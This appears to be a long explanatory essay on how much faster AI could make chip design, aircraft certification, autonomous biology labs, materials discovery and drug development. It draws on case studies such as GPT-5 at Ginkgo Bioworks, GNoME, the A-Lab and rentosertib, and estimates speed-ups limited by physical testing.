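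AI's contribution to chip design has caused the most argument at the layout stage. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that a learning system, later named AlphaChip, could place the large blocks of a chip in under six hours and match or beat the results of human experts. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and commercial software generally did better. They also found that the score the system was learning to improve, based mostly on wire length and crowding, poorly predicted the quality of the finished layout. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated the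 complaints, let the paper stand and published an addendum.

The two sides still disagree. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Google has used AlphaChip in four generations of TPUs. This is good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that they beat the best alternative, because outsiders can't rerun the comparison on Google's confidential designs. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate chip design more fully. Goldie says that designing a chip now takes six months to two years, and that if it took a week, companies could afford custom chips for many more uses.

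If she succeeds and the first three stages in the table shrink from 16 months to one week, the whole project would take a little over 8 months instead of 24, making it about 2.9 times as fast. Most projects would gain more, because their first chips don't work well enough to sell. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of projects got the chip right the first time. Making new masks, then fabricating and testing a second version, would add 8 months, for a total of 32. If the faster process got the chip right the first time, it would finish 3.9 times as fast as that.

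The remaining 8 months are hard to shorten by thinking. A factory can rush one customer's chips through, but usually by making other customers wait.

### Aircraft, engines and the regulator

Chip designers can trust their simulations because the factory has already measured how its transistors behave, and every new chip uses the same few kinds of transistor. Aircraft designers have a harder job because, although they can compute the airflow over a wing quite well, they also need to know how a large structure ages and what happens when something breaks.

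Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could speed up about 30% of what holds back commercial aviation. Even if that part took no time, progress would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast, because manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, test them, persuade regulators and set up production lines. He is probably right to rule out a tenfold speedup, but 30% may be too low for a superintelligence, because test programmes include a lot of thinking. Airbus flew five A350 test aircraft for about 2,600 hours in the 15 months between the first flight and certification, or about an hour a day for each aircraft. Much of the remaining time went on preparing flights, studying the data and making changes, which better planning could shorten. If AI also eliminated half of the other 70%, progress would be about 2.9 times as fast.

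Fatigue tests are slower and can take years. Metal can crack after thousands of repetitions of a load it would easily survive once, so engineers put a whole airframe in a rig and bend it through at least twice as many simulated flights as it should make in service. These tests need not delay the first deliveries, because American rules let an airliner enter service before testing ends, as long as no aircraft makes more than half as many flights as the test airframe has completed.

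Regulators already accept some calculations in place of tests. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and manufacturers may demonstrate this by analysis alone if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. In 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke in a test at about 1.45 times the greatest expected load. Airbus strengthened the wing and calculated that the new version would hold, and the European regulator accepted this without asking Airbus to break another wing. The calculation was credible largely because the first wing's test had shown how accurate the model was. American regulators similarly let manufacturers of aircraft seats use computer models of a crash once they have checked the models against real crash tests.

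Engine manufacturers have less leeway. They have to show that the casing will contain the debris if a fan blade comes off at full speed, usually by blowing a blade off a running engine with a small explosive charge. American rules also require a similar test for a turbine blade, but analysis can replace whichever of the two tests would unbalance the engine less.

Better simulation could probably first replace repeat tests and tests of small variations on a familiar design. A superintelligence might therefore prefer such variations, even if it could think of a better engine made of a new alloy. The new alloy would need years of measurements before a regulator had grounds to trust a simulation of it, although those measurements could run in parallel.

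Simulations also model the part as designed, which can differ from the part the factory makes. In 2023 the engine maker Pratt & Whitney disclosed that contaminated metal powder had got into discs it made between 2015 and 2021, which could make them crack early. Airlines had to ground hundreds of aircraft for inspections. The engine had passed certification years before, and even a perfect simulation of its design would not have revealed the contamination.

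## A laboratory run by a language model: GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

Biologists can't yet reliably calculate how much protein a mixture of cell parts, salts and sugars will make, so they have to test mixtures by experiment. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. One of the best documented examples comes from a study that OpenAI published in February 2026 with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic laboratories. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the best recipe made a test protein at a cost 40% below the previous record.

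The study took six months, but GPT-5 may have spent only about six hours of that time thinking. Running GPT-5 faster would therefore have saved almost no time, although a more capable model might have saved months.

### How the loop works

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, keep their molecular machinery, and mix this cell extract with building blocks, a source of energy, and DNA that encodes the protein they want. The method is hard to improve because dozens of possible ingredients affect one another.

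Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate, which is a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tests 78 mixtures, with four wells for each, and the remaining wells hold controls and protein samples of known concentration.
2. A program checks that the laboratory has the ingredients and can dispense the volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed, because some failed this check.
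3. Robots put 20 microlitres of each mixture, less than half a drop, into its wells and usually keep the plate at 30°C for 20 hours.
4. An instrument measures how much protein each well contains. GPT-5 receives the results, analyses them, writes a notebook entry and designs more plates.

The test protein was a version of the green fluorescent protein found in jellyfish. Its brightness shows how much of it a well contains, so the robots could measure thousands of wells quickly.

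Only two of 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 included so many ingredients that the wells held too much liquid. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water for a plate, which seems to be this one. In the other, a unit conversion error left the wells with only two sugars, glucose and ribose, and they made no protein.

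The 480 plates covered 29,527 mixtures over six rounds, though the figures for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. The headline totals of 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates presumably include other runs.

### What the 40% measures

The previous record belonged to Michael Jewett's research group. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group found a recipe that yields 2.39 grams of the same protein per litre. Smith and colleagues put the full cost of that recipe at $698 per gram. Smith and colleagues' own cheapest recipe yields 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which is a 27% higher yield at a 40% lower cost.

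They took the figures for the old recipe from Jewett's group instead of making the recipe again. Yields can depend on the batch of cell extract and on the laboratory, so a side-by-side test would have been more convincing. Jewett's group had run such a test on nine earlier recipes before it began its own search.

The record also comes from tubes that people filled by hand. Mixtures get less oxygen in the robots' plates and make far less protein there, so results from plates are an imperfect guide to results in tubes. The recipe that was cheapest in tubes made only 0.29 grams per litre in plates, barely more than the roughly 0.25 that Jewett's recipe makes there. Of the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield in plates was only the fifth cheapest in tubes. AlphaEvolve's users face the same problem when the score they can measure quickly differs from the result they want.

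Roughly half of the saving came from the higher yield and half from a cheaper mixture. Cell extract and DNA make up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost, and the people who wrote the robots' instructions, not GPT-5, had fixed both at lower doses than Jewett's group used. If nothing else had changed, those doses would have cut the cost by 20%, to about $560 per gram. Lower doses would normally be expected to make less protein, but the yield went up, so something else in the mixture must have more than made up for them.

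### How much of the gain came from GPT-5

People chose the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 could work, as Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026) in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. They also wrote the robots' instructions, made the cell extract, bought the ingredients and loaded the machines. When identical wells gave very different results in the first round, GPT-5 pointed this out in its notebook, and Ginkgo's staff tested new stock solutions by hand until the typical variation within a plate fell to 17%.

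The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when people changed many things at once. They gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and an early version of the paper describing Jewett's recipe. Ginkgo's staff had also just switched to a different DNA design and a better way of preparing cell extract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that it is therefore hard to tell what caused the gain. Smith and colleagues didn't test the changes one at a time, and they didn't report how well a simpler search program would have done with the same robots.

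The best evidence for GPT-5's own contribution is that, before it had seen Jewett's recipe, it suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with a cheaper form. This swap was central to the record GPT-5 was trying to beat. It may have learned the swap from its training data, though, because several older recipes listed by Olsen and colleagues already used the cheaper form. According to Buntz, Jewett told *Nature* that GPT-5's final recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was difficult to know how much his group's work had helped. He still called the result "a pretty big deal" in *Scientific American*.

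The robots' contribution is easier to measure. Jewett's group tested 1,231 mixtures in about 175 hours of laboratory work. At that rate, 29,527 mixtures would take about 4,200 hours, or six months of full-time work for four people. The robots saved a lot of pipetting, but how much labour they saved overall is less clear, because Smith and colleagues credit eight people with loading and unloading materials and doing the manual experiments.

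The new recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the team used one of its six best recipes to make twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine. Jewett's group made more than 20 proteins with its own recipe, including complete antibodies, and got it to work at three sites. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the gains still have to be shown for other proteins and other cell-free systems. The study had not been peer reviewed when Michigan Public (2026) reported on it in June, and no independent laboratory seems to have published a replication. Other laboratories could attempt one, because the improved mixture is now on sale.

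### Where the six months went

The six rounds took six months. The first three took about four months and the last three only two.

According to Scientific American, GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments. Six cycles would take about six of the roughly 4,400 hours in six months. If it needed an hour for every plate, including the rejected designs, the total would be about 960 hours, but OpenAI could still have finished in an hour by running 960 copies at once.

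Waiting for the protein to form took longer. Each plate needed 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, so six rounds of waiting would have taken five to eight days if the plates in each round ran at the same time.

That leaves nearly 175 days, which Smith and colleagues don't break down into robot time, preparation and deliveries. Some of that time went on sharing the robots with other users and correcting the stock solutions. Materials had to come by ordinary delivery, although the designs reached Boston over the internet. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. Ginkgo had to order the new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and they became available only in the third or fourth round. It couldn't buy most of the enzymes on the list. People also spent time planning and making decisions, which a superintelligence could do instead.

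We can use these figures to estimate roughly what different improvements would save. The last two rows of the table assume that a round takes two days, with 20 hours for the reaction and the rest for filling, moving and measuring the plates.

| What changes | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinks infinitely fast | 6 months minus 6 hours | 1.001 |
| The first three rounds go as fast as the last three | 4 months | 1.5 |
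| Three fast rounds are enough | 2 months | 3 |
| Six rounds take two days each | 12 days | 15 |
| Three rounds take two days each | 6 days | 30 |

Better thinking could help most with the second and third rows. A better planner might have noticed before the first round that some solutions were too thick or too concentrated to dispense accurately, or asked for better DNA and cell extract at the beginning. Three rounds might not have been enough for GPT-5 itself, since it used data from the early rounds in the later ones. The last two rows mostly require keeping robots free and shelves stocked, which costs money. Even if a designer's first recipe were perfect, confirming that would take about a day.

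### Running more experiments at once

More robots would let Ginkgo fill more plates a day, though each plate would still need 20 hours. How much this helps depends on whether the experiments can run in parallel or each has to wait for the previous one's result.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the highest concentration at which an ingredient stays dissolved, out of 1,000 possible levels. Each test shows only whether the ingredient dissolves at one level. With one test per round, she can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes ten rounds. With n tests per round, she can divide the range into n + 1 parts each time.

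| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Parallel testing saves time here but uses many more tests, and the savings shrink quickly. Going from one test per round to nine saves seven rounds, while going from 31 to 999 saves only one. Jewett's group ran 43 rounds with an average of 29 mixtures each, while GPT-5's six rounds averaged nearly 5,000.

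Smaller volumes also raise throughput. A plate with 1,536 wells holds four times as many tests as one with 384, and each test uses less of the expensive ingredients. The drug company Recursion uses such plates and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. At that rate, Recursion would produce as many data points in about half a day as the GPT-5 study did in six months, although it photographs cells instead of making proteins. However, tiny amounts are harder to dispense accurately and, as the GPT-5 study found, the mixture may behave differently in a small well.

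Faster measurements help most when measuring is the slow part of an experiment. Araceli Biosciences and Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) have equipped Ginkgo's laboratory with an instrument that photographs all the cells on a 1,536-well plate in under four minutes. If photographing a plate used to take an hour and the cells had to grow for 20 hours first, the instrument would make the whole experiment less than 5% faster.

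None of this makes living things grow faster. Many human cells take about a day to divide in a dish, so ten rounds of division take about ten days whether there is one dish or a thousand. Even the "cell-free" study depended on growing bacteria for the extract. Testing a treatment meant to slow ageing in mice could take two or three years, and using more mice would make the result more precise but wouldn't produce it sooner. Bigger trials do catch more rare side effects, but they need more patients, which laboratory robots can't supply. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients. If the side effect appears only after five years, the trial also has to last five years. A superintelligence could look for earlier warning signs, but somebody would have to check that they predicted the later harm.

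Researchers disagree about how much it helps to run more experiments. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, which is developing AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". His company has a commercial interest in this view, but it also fits Amodei's account of CRISPR, where the missing step was a connection nobody had made. Brad Ringeisen, who heads the Innovative Genomics Institute, complains that 90% of attempts in his field fail, and he would rather have better models of disease than more attempts with the same failure rate. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect laboratories that develop biological manufacturing to combine AI with continued human oversight, because living systems are complex, safety rules apply and experiments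 have to run at several scales.

### Autonomous laboratories since the GPT-5 study

GPT-5 decided what to mix, but people wrote the robots' instructions. A system called AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates more of that work. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that AutoDNA's AI agents search the literature, choose ingredients, write the code that runs the instruments, and revise the plan after seeing the results. The team described its results in *Nature* in November 2026. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 machine operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back correctly. This shows that it can carry out a long procedure reliably, but not that it can discover anything. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026) adds that AutoDNA made DNA with yields comparable to experts' yields, and that running several procedures at once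 was 3.2 times faster.

Ginkgo's own laboratory has grown to more than 100 robotic carts, each with an instrument. Araceli Biosciences and Ginkgo Bioworks say that dozens of scientists use it every day and get their data the next day. If GPT-5's successors could get next-day data in every round, the last two rows of the speed-up table would look realistic, as long as the materials were in stock. Building new laboratories takes much longer. The US Department of Energy is paying Ginkgo to build one with 97 robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which should open by 2030.

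## Finding new materials: GNoME and the A-Lab

Computers now propose new materials far faster than laboratories can make them. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 381,000 new stable crystals. On the same day, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made dozens of predicted compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon argued that few or none of those compounds were new, and in 2026 the Berkeley team corrected its paper.

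Even a correct prediction means only that a compound can probably exist. Someone still has to find a way to make it, purify it, show that it lasts, produce it by the tonne and persuade a manufacturer to use it.

### How a computer predicts a crystal

In a crystal, the same small arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction, so a chemist can describe the whole crystal by giving the shape of one repeating box and the position of each atom in it. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the crystal's energy from this description, using an approximation to quantum mechanics. Atoms tend to settle into arrangements with low energy, and a compound is stable only if its energy is lower than that of anything else the same atoms could form.

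Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, whose energy is 100 units per atom lower than that of the separate elements. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB with two atoms of A left over. Half of the atoms would then be in AB, so the mixture would average 50 units per atom below the elements. If DFT puts A₃B 60 units per atom below the elements, it should be stable. If DFT puts it only 40 units below, it should tend to break up into AB and A.

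The convex hull is the lowest energy that the atoms can reach at each composition. Compounds on the hull are stable, and those above it tend to break down, though some take practically forever. Diamond lies slightly above the hull because graphite has a lower energy.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

DFT is too slow to run on a billion candidates. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME uses a neural network to select which ones to run it on. The network first learned to estimate energies by training on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database. GNoME then generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. The network picked the most promising candidates, DFT calculated their energies, and the results became training data for the next round.

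The share of the network's selections that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% in the first round to over 80% after six rounds. GNoME also searched from chemical formulas alone, trying 100 random structures for each promising formula, and the success rate of that search rose from under 3% to 33%. Altogether, GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many were unstable compared with other new structures, so only 381,000 ended up on the new hull.

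Experimenters had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures by the time the paper came out. That is 0.2% of 381,000, which is a poor measure of the success rate because nobody had tried to make most of the others. When Merchant and colleagues repeated some calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of the new compounds of two or three elements remained stable.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri, two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked whether GNoME's compounds were novel, credible and useful. According to 404 Media, none of the compounds in their random sample met all three criteria. The chemists prefer to call them "compounds" and reserve "material" for something with a demonstrated use. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stood by all the claims in its paper, according to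 Silicon Republic.

The complaint about usefulness seems a little unfair, because Merchant and colleagues mainly claimed that the crystals were stable. A random sample is also a poor way to look for rare successes. If a sample of 300 contained none, about 1% of the database, or 3,800 compounds, could still pass.

Their complaint about credibility is more serious. The Stack quotes them as saying that many of GNoME's entries put metal ions in an order that is unlikely in the real world. Two similar metals often share the same positions in a crystal at random, like brown and white eggs in a tray. DFT needs a definite atom in each position, so databases list only ordered versions. Heat favours random mixing, and at 1,000°C, mixing two elements equally can lower the free energy, which determines stability at that temperature, by up to 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) for each shared position.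 If half of the atoms sit in such positions, that comes to 38 meV per atom, more than three times the 11 meV error of GNoME's network. A search that leaves disorder out of its score can therefore predict the wrong material even when its energies are nearly right.

### Starting from the property

GNoME searches for stable crystals, and people then have to find uses for them. Generative models can instead start with the properties a particular use requires. MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers described in *Nature* in 2025, begins with random atoms in a random box and adjusts them step by step until they resemble a stable crystal, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. With further training on crystals whose properties are known, it can generate crystals intended to have a particular stiffness or magnetic strength.

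In one test, Microsoft's team used MatterGen to design a compound with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals. The model generated TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and partners in Shenzhen made it and measured 169 gigapascals. That is a fairly good result for a purely computational design. But the two metals in the sample were disordered, and chemists had already made a disordered form in 1971, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*.

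### How the A-Lab makes a compound

A chemist who knows that a compound should be stable still needs a recipe for making it. The A-Lab, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, finds recipes by trial. For each target compound, a program trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of ingredients based on similar known compounds, and another program suggests a temperature. Robot arms mix the powders, heat them for four hours in one of four furnaces, let them cool, grind them and measure them with X-rays.

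If less than half of the product is the target, a third program plans another attempt. It works out which ingredients reacted with each other and tries to avoid forming intermediate compounds that release little energy when they turn into the target. For example, the first recipes for one calcium iron phosphate formed two compounds so stable that turning them into the target released only 8 meV per atom. The program found ingredients that formed a different compound, which released 77 meV per atom in the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

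The A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets in 17 days, by the corrected count. It tried 353 recipes, of which only 30% worked. If the best recipe for each target had been known in advance, the lab would have needed 57 attempts, or about three days at the same rate. Better thinking could have made this work about six times faster with the same robots and furnaces.

At the A-Lab's actual rate, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals. Even with perfect recipes it would need about 50 years, so a superintelligence would have to build more laboratories or choose which crystals to skip.

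Better recipes wouldn't have produced every target either. Of the 17 that the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Szymanski and colleagues made two of them by grinding the powders again and heating them to higher temperatures, which the robots weren't set up to do. For three others, the calculated stability was probably wrong. Across all 57 targets, a compound's calculated stability had no clear relation to whether the A-Lab could make it.

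### Whether the compounds were new

The original paper claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. The lab identified each powder by comparing the angles at which it reflected X-rays with the patterns expected for known and predicted crystals. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound share their main reflections. The ordered version produces extra reflections, but these can be very faint, so software can easily mistake one version for the other.

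In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that chemists had already reported most of the rest. Leeman and colleagues also argued that automatic analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable.

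Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* (2026) that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. Unlike Leeman's team, however, they count a disordered version of the target as a success.

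This reply doesn't rebut the claim that the A-Lab discovered nothing new to science. The result about recipes is still useful, because the A-Lab made most of these compounds even though its programs had not seen recipes for them. Even after the correction, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, credits the A-Lab with the original figure of 41 new compounds.

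Di Gianluca and colleagues ran a stricter test. They tried to make 34 compounds from three large databases, all predicted to be stable or nearly stable, by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only three were new and had the ordered structure that at least one database had predicted. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted one. Ten came out disordered, and most of the others formed mixtures of different compounds. Another method might produce some of the compounds that failed, since arc melting doesn't suit every compound.

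Other teams have had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 predicted sulphides and selenides. Success therefore seems to depend heavily on choosing the right targets, and better software could help with that fairly soon. A program that estimates the risk of disorder from the chemical formula alone gave the three new compounds a risk of about 20%, and gave most of the compounds that came out disordered a risk above 50%.

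### Materials companies in 2026

Investors have put a lot of money into companies that combine prediction with robotic laboratories. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with Liam Fedus, one of the creators of ChatGPT. It started with a claimed $300 million in seed funding, according to McKay's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"*. The company's main goal is a high-temperature superconductor, and its first laboratory makes powders (Contrary Research, *Periodic Labs*). The A-Lab's Gerbrand Ceder is chief science officer of Radical AI, whose laboratory can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*.

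Large companies have become customers of AI materials companies. In December 2026 Amazon announced it would spend up to $100 million on work in Lila Sciences' laboratories, as Reuters reported in *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*. Amazon wants better cooling for data centres, cleaner fuels, packaging coatings that seal with heat, and fewer of the tiny flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. CuspAI, a British company, says it searched 300 trillion possible molecular structures for the Finnish chemicals maker Kemira and delivered 20 candidates in six months, a job that used to take Kemira years. The candidates need further testing.

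General-purpose AI models seem weaker at finding new materials than at mathematics. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested whether seven of them could find new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven found candidates that looked good in calculations, and the best model averaged four per run, but only one candidate across all the models had a plausible recipe for making it. The company, which sells this kind of research, also gave leading models several days on each of five open problems in materials science. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that they made little progress. Discovered Materials co-founder Advaith Sridhar still expects to find an industrially useful material within a year.

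In May 2025, after a confidential investigation, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in a paper that had seemed to give direct evidence that AI greatly speeds up this kind of research. MIT said it had no confidence in the data either, but did not publish its detailed findings, citing student privacy. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student, had posted the paper, about a company with more than 1,000 researchers, in November 2024. He claimed that teams using AI found 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder. *Nature* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", as Futurism recalls in *More than just embarrassing*. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers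 had thanked in the paper, later asked people not to rely on it. Rock-Torcivia's article of January 2026 credits the same 44% figure to a consultancy, so the claim may still be circulating under another name.

### From a predicted powder to a car battery

Materials often pass a laboratory test and then fail because they cost too much, wear out quickly or can't be made in large enough quantities, according to Amazon's announcement, which Business News This Week reprinted as *Amazon Unveils Labs to Accelerate Materials Discovery*. Many steps remain after a successful prediction, for example with a new battery electrolyte, the substance that carries charged atoms between the electrodes.

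In January 2024 Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that they had narrowed 32 million candidate materials down to 18 in about 80 hours of computing. The laboratory then made one of them, a solid electrolyte containing lithium, sodium, yttrium and chlorine, and built a small working battery with it. The whole project took less than nine months. This is probably the same electrolyte that EIN Presswire's *Accelerating Discovery* credits partly to data from the Materials Project. Chemists already knew similar compounds with only lithium or only sodium, so the new material was a small step from familiar chemistry.

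Before using such a material in a car, a manufacturer would have to control impurities. Calculations usually assume a perfect crystal, but chlorides of this kind absorb water from the air, which can ruin them. The factory would therefore need very dry rooms. Tiny cracks or gaps between grains of powder can also block the moving atoms. A superintelligence might predict many of these problems, but it would need measurements of real powder to know how bad they were.

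Durability tests come next. A thousand cycles of charging and draining at six hours each take 250 days, and testing more batteries at once doesn't shorten this. Batteries also age when they aren't being used. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions run twice as fast for every 10°C of extra heat, so a test at 30°C above normal could imitate ten years of ageing in 15 months. This works only if heat speeds up the same reactions that would make the battery fail in normal use. Engineers can check this against old batteries if the chemistry is familiar, but a new chemistry has no ten-year-old batteries to compare with.

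A shortage of ingredients can limit scale-up. Yttrium makes up about a quarter of this electrolyte's weight. If each car needed 20 kg of the electrolyte, a million cars would need about 5,000 tonnes of yttrium, a large share of the world's current output. Mines and refineries would have to expand first, and the price would probably rise in the meantime. A superintelligence would presumably notice this before anyone made the powder, and look for an electrolyte based on a more common metal.

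Finally, the carmaker has to approve the battery. It tests cells for safety and consistency, including cells from the production line that will supply the cars, because small changes in manufacturing can affect how a cell behaves. If the supplier later changes the material, the carmaker repeats some of these tests.

The table gives rough guesses at how long each step might take, done one after another.

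| Step | Today | With far better thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and making a powder | 1 year | 1 month |
| Purifying it and building good cells | 2 years | 6 months |
| Testing durability | 2 years | 1 year |
| Building a pilot line and a factory | 4 years | 2½ years |
| Getting a carmaker's approval | 3 years | 2 years |
| Total | 12 years | about 6 years |

If these guesses are right, the whole project goes only twice as fast, even though choosing and making the powder goes twelve times as fast. If the company also overlapped the steps, building the factory during the durability tests and completing half of the approval work during construction, the total would fall to about four years.

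Companies avoid this today because they might build a factory for a material that fails. If a $1 billion factory would be useless for anything else and the material has a 50% chance of failing, the expected loss is $500 million. If better predictions cut the chance of failure to 10%, the expected loss falls to $100 million, and starting early might well be worth it. A superintelligence could therefore save time even on tests it couldn't shorten, if investors trusted its predictions.

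Some materials designed by computer have reached the market. The American company QuesTek used calculations, though not today's kind of AI, to design Ferrium S53, a corrosion-resistant steel for aircraft landing gear. A US Air Force jet first flew with a part made from it in December 2010, about ten years after the work began.

The waiting time depends heavily on what the material is for. A company could test a packaging coating against moisture and rough handling in weeks, and a failure would spoil some parcels. Steel for a nuclear reactor has to withstand decades of radiation. Test reactors can deliver the same dose in a few years, but the damage can differ when it builds up that quickly, so operators also put samples of the steel inside working reactors and remove them for testing over the following decades.

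## Developing a drug: rentosertib

Drugs have to be tested on people because nobody can simulate the human body well enough to replace those tests. Rentosertib is a pill for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, which took about 18 months. If the drug works, it could reach patients around 2030, about eleven years after the project began.

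No drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Finding candidates faster would bring the first approval only slightly sooner, because trials take most of the development time. AI could do more for patients by picking drugs that are more likely to work, since only about 12 of every 100 candidates that enter human trials are approved.

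### How AI chose the target and designed the molecule

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue gradually replaces healthy lung. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years. Two drugs approved in 2014, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the damage but don't stop it.

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, called the target, and changing what it does. A company that picks the wrong target may find out only years later, when the drug fails in patients. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's program PandaOmics ranked possible targets. The program combined measurements of patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. To check the method, the team trained it on data from before a certain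 date and tested whether it could predict which targets drug companies took up afterwards.

People first restricted the search to kinases, proteins that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for targets that were new and that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK ranked highest. Nobody had studied TNIK as a target for this disease, so the program does seem to have picked out a connection that researchers had overlooked. Zuojun Xu, who leads the current trial, goes a little too far in saying that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, because Ren and colleagues cite earlier research connecting it to several of the processes that drive scarring.

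A second program, Chemistry42, designed molecules to fit TNIK, whose shape other scientists had already measured. Insilico's team specified that the molecules should fill the pocket where the kinase normally holds its fuel, form a bond at one specific point, and reach into a hollow behind the pocket. These hollows vary more between kinases than the pockets do, so a molecule that fills one is less likely to block the wrong protein. The first molecules attached tightly to TNIK but would have made poor drugs, because liver enzymes destroyed them quickly, they barely dissolved, and they interfered with the enzymes that clear other medicines from the body. Further rounds of design and testing fixed enough of these problems to produce rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats.

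The 18 months run from the start of the search for a target to the choice of a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company takes into the safety tests required before human trials. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the 18 months and the reported cost of about $150,000 are the industry's own figures. Insilico also had a target whose shape was known, an advantage many projects lack.

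### From healthy volunteers to 71 patients

A phase 1 trial tests whether a drug is safe and at what dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. In its main phase 1 trial, Insilico gave rentosertib or a placebo to 78 healthy volunteers and found no serious obstacle. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and a phase 2a trial is a small, early phase 2 trial.

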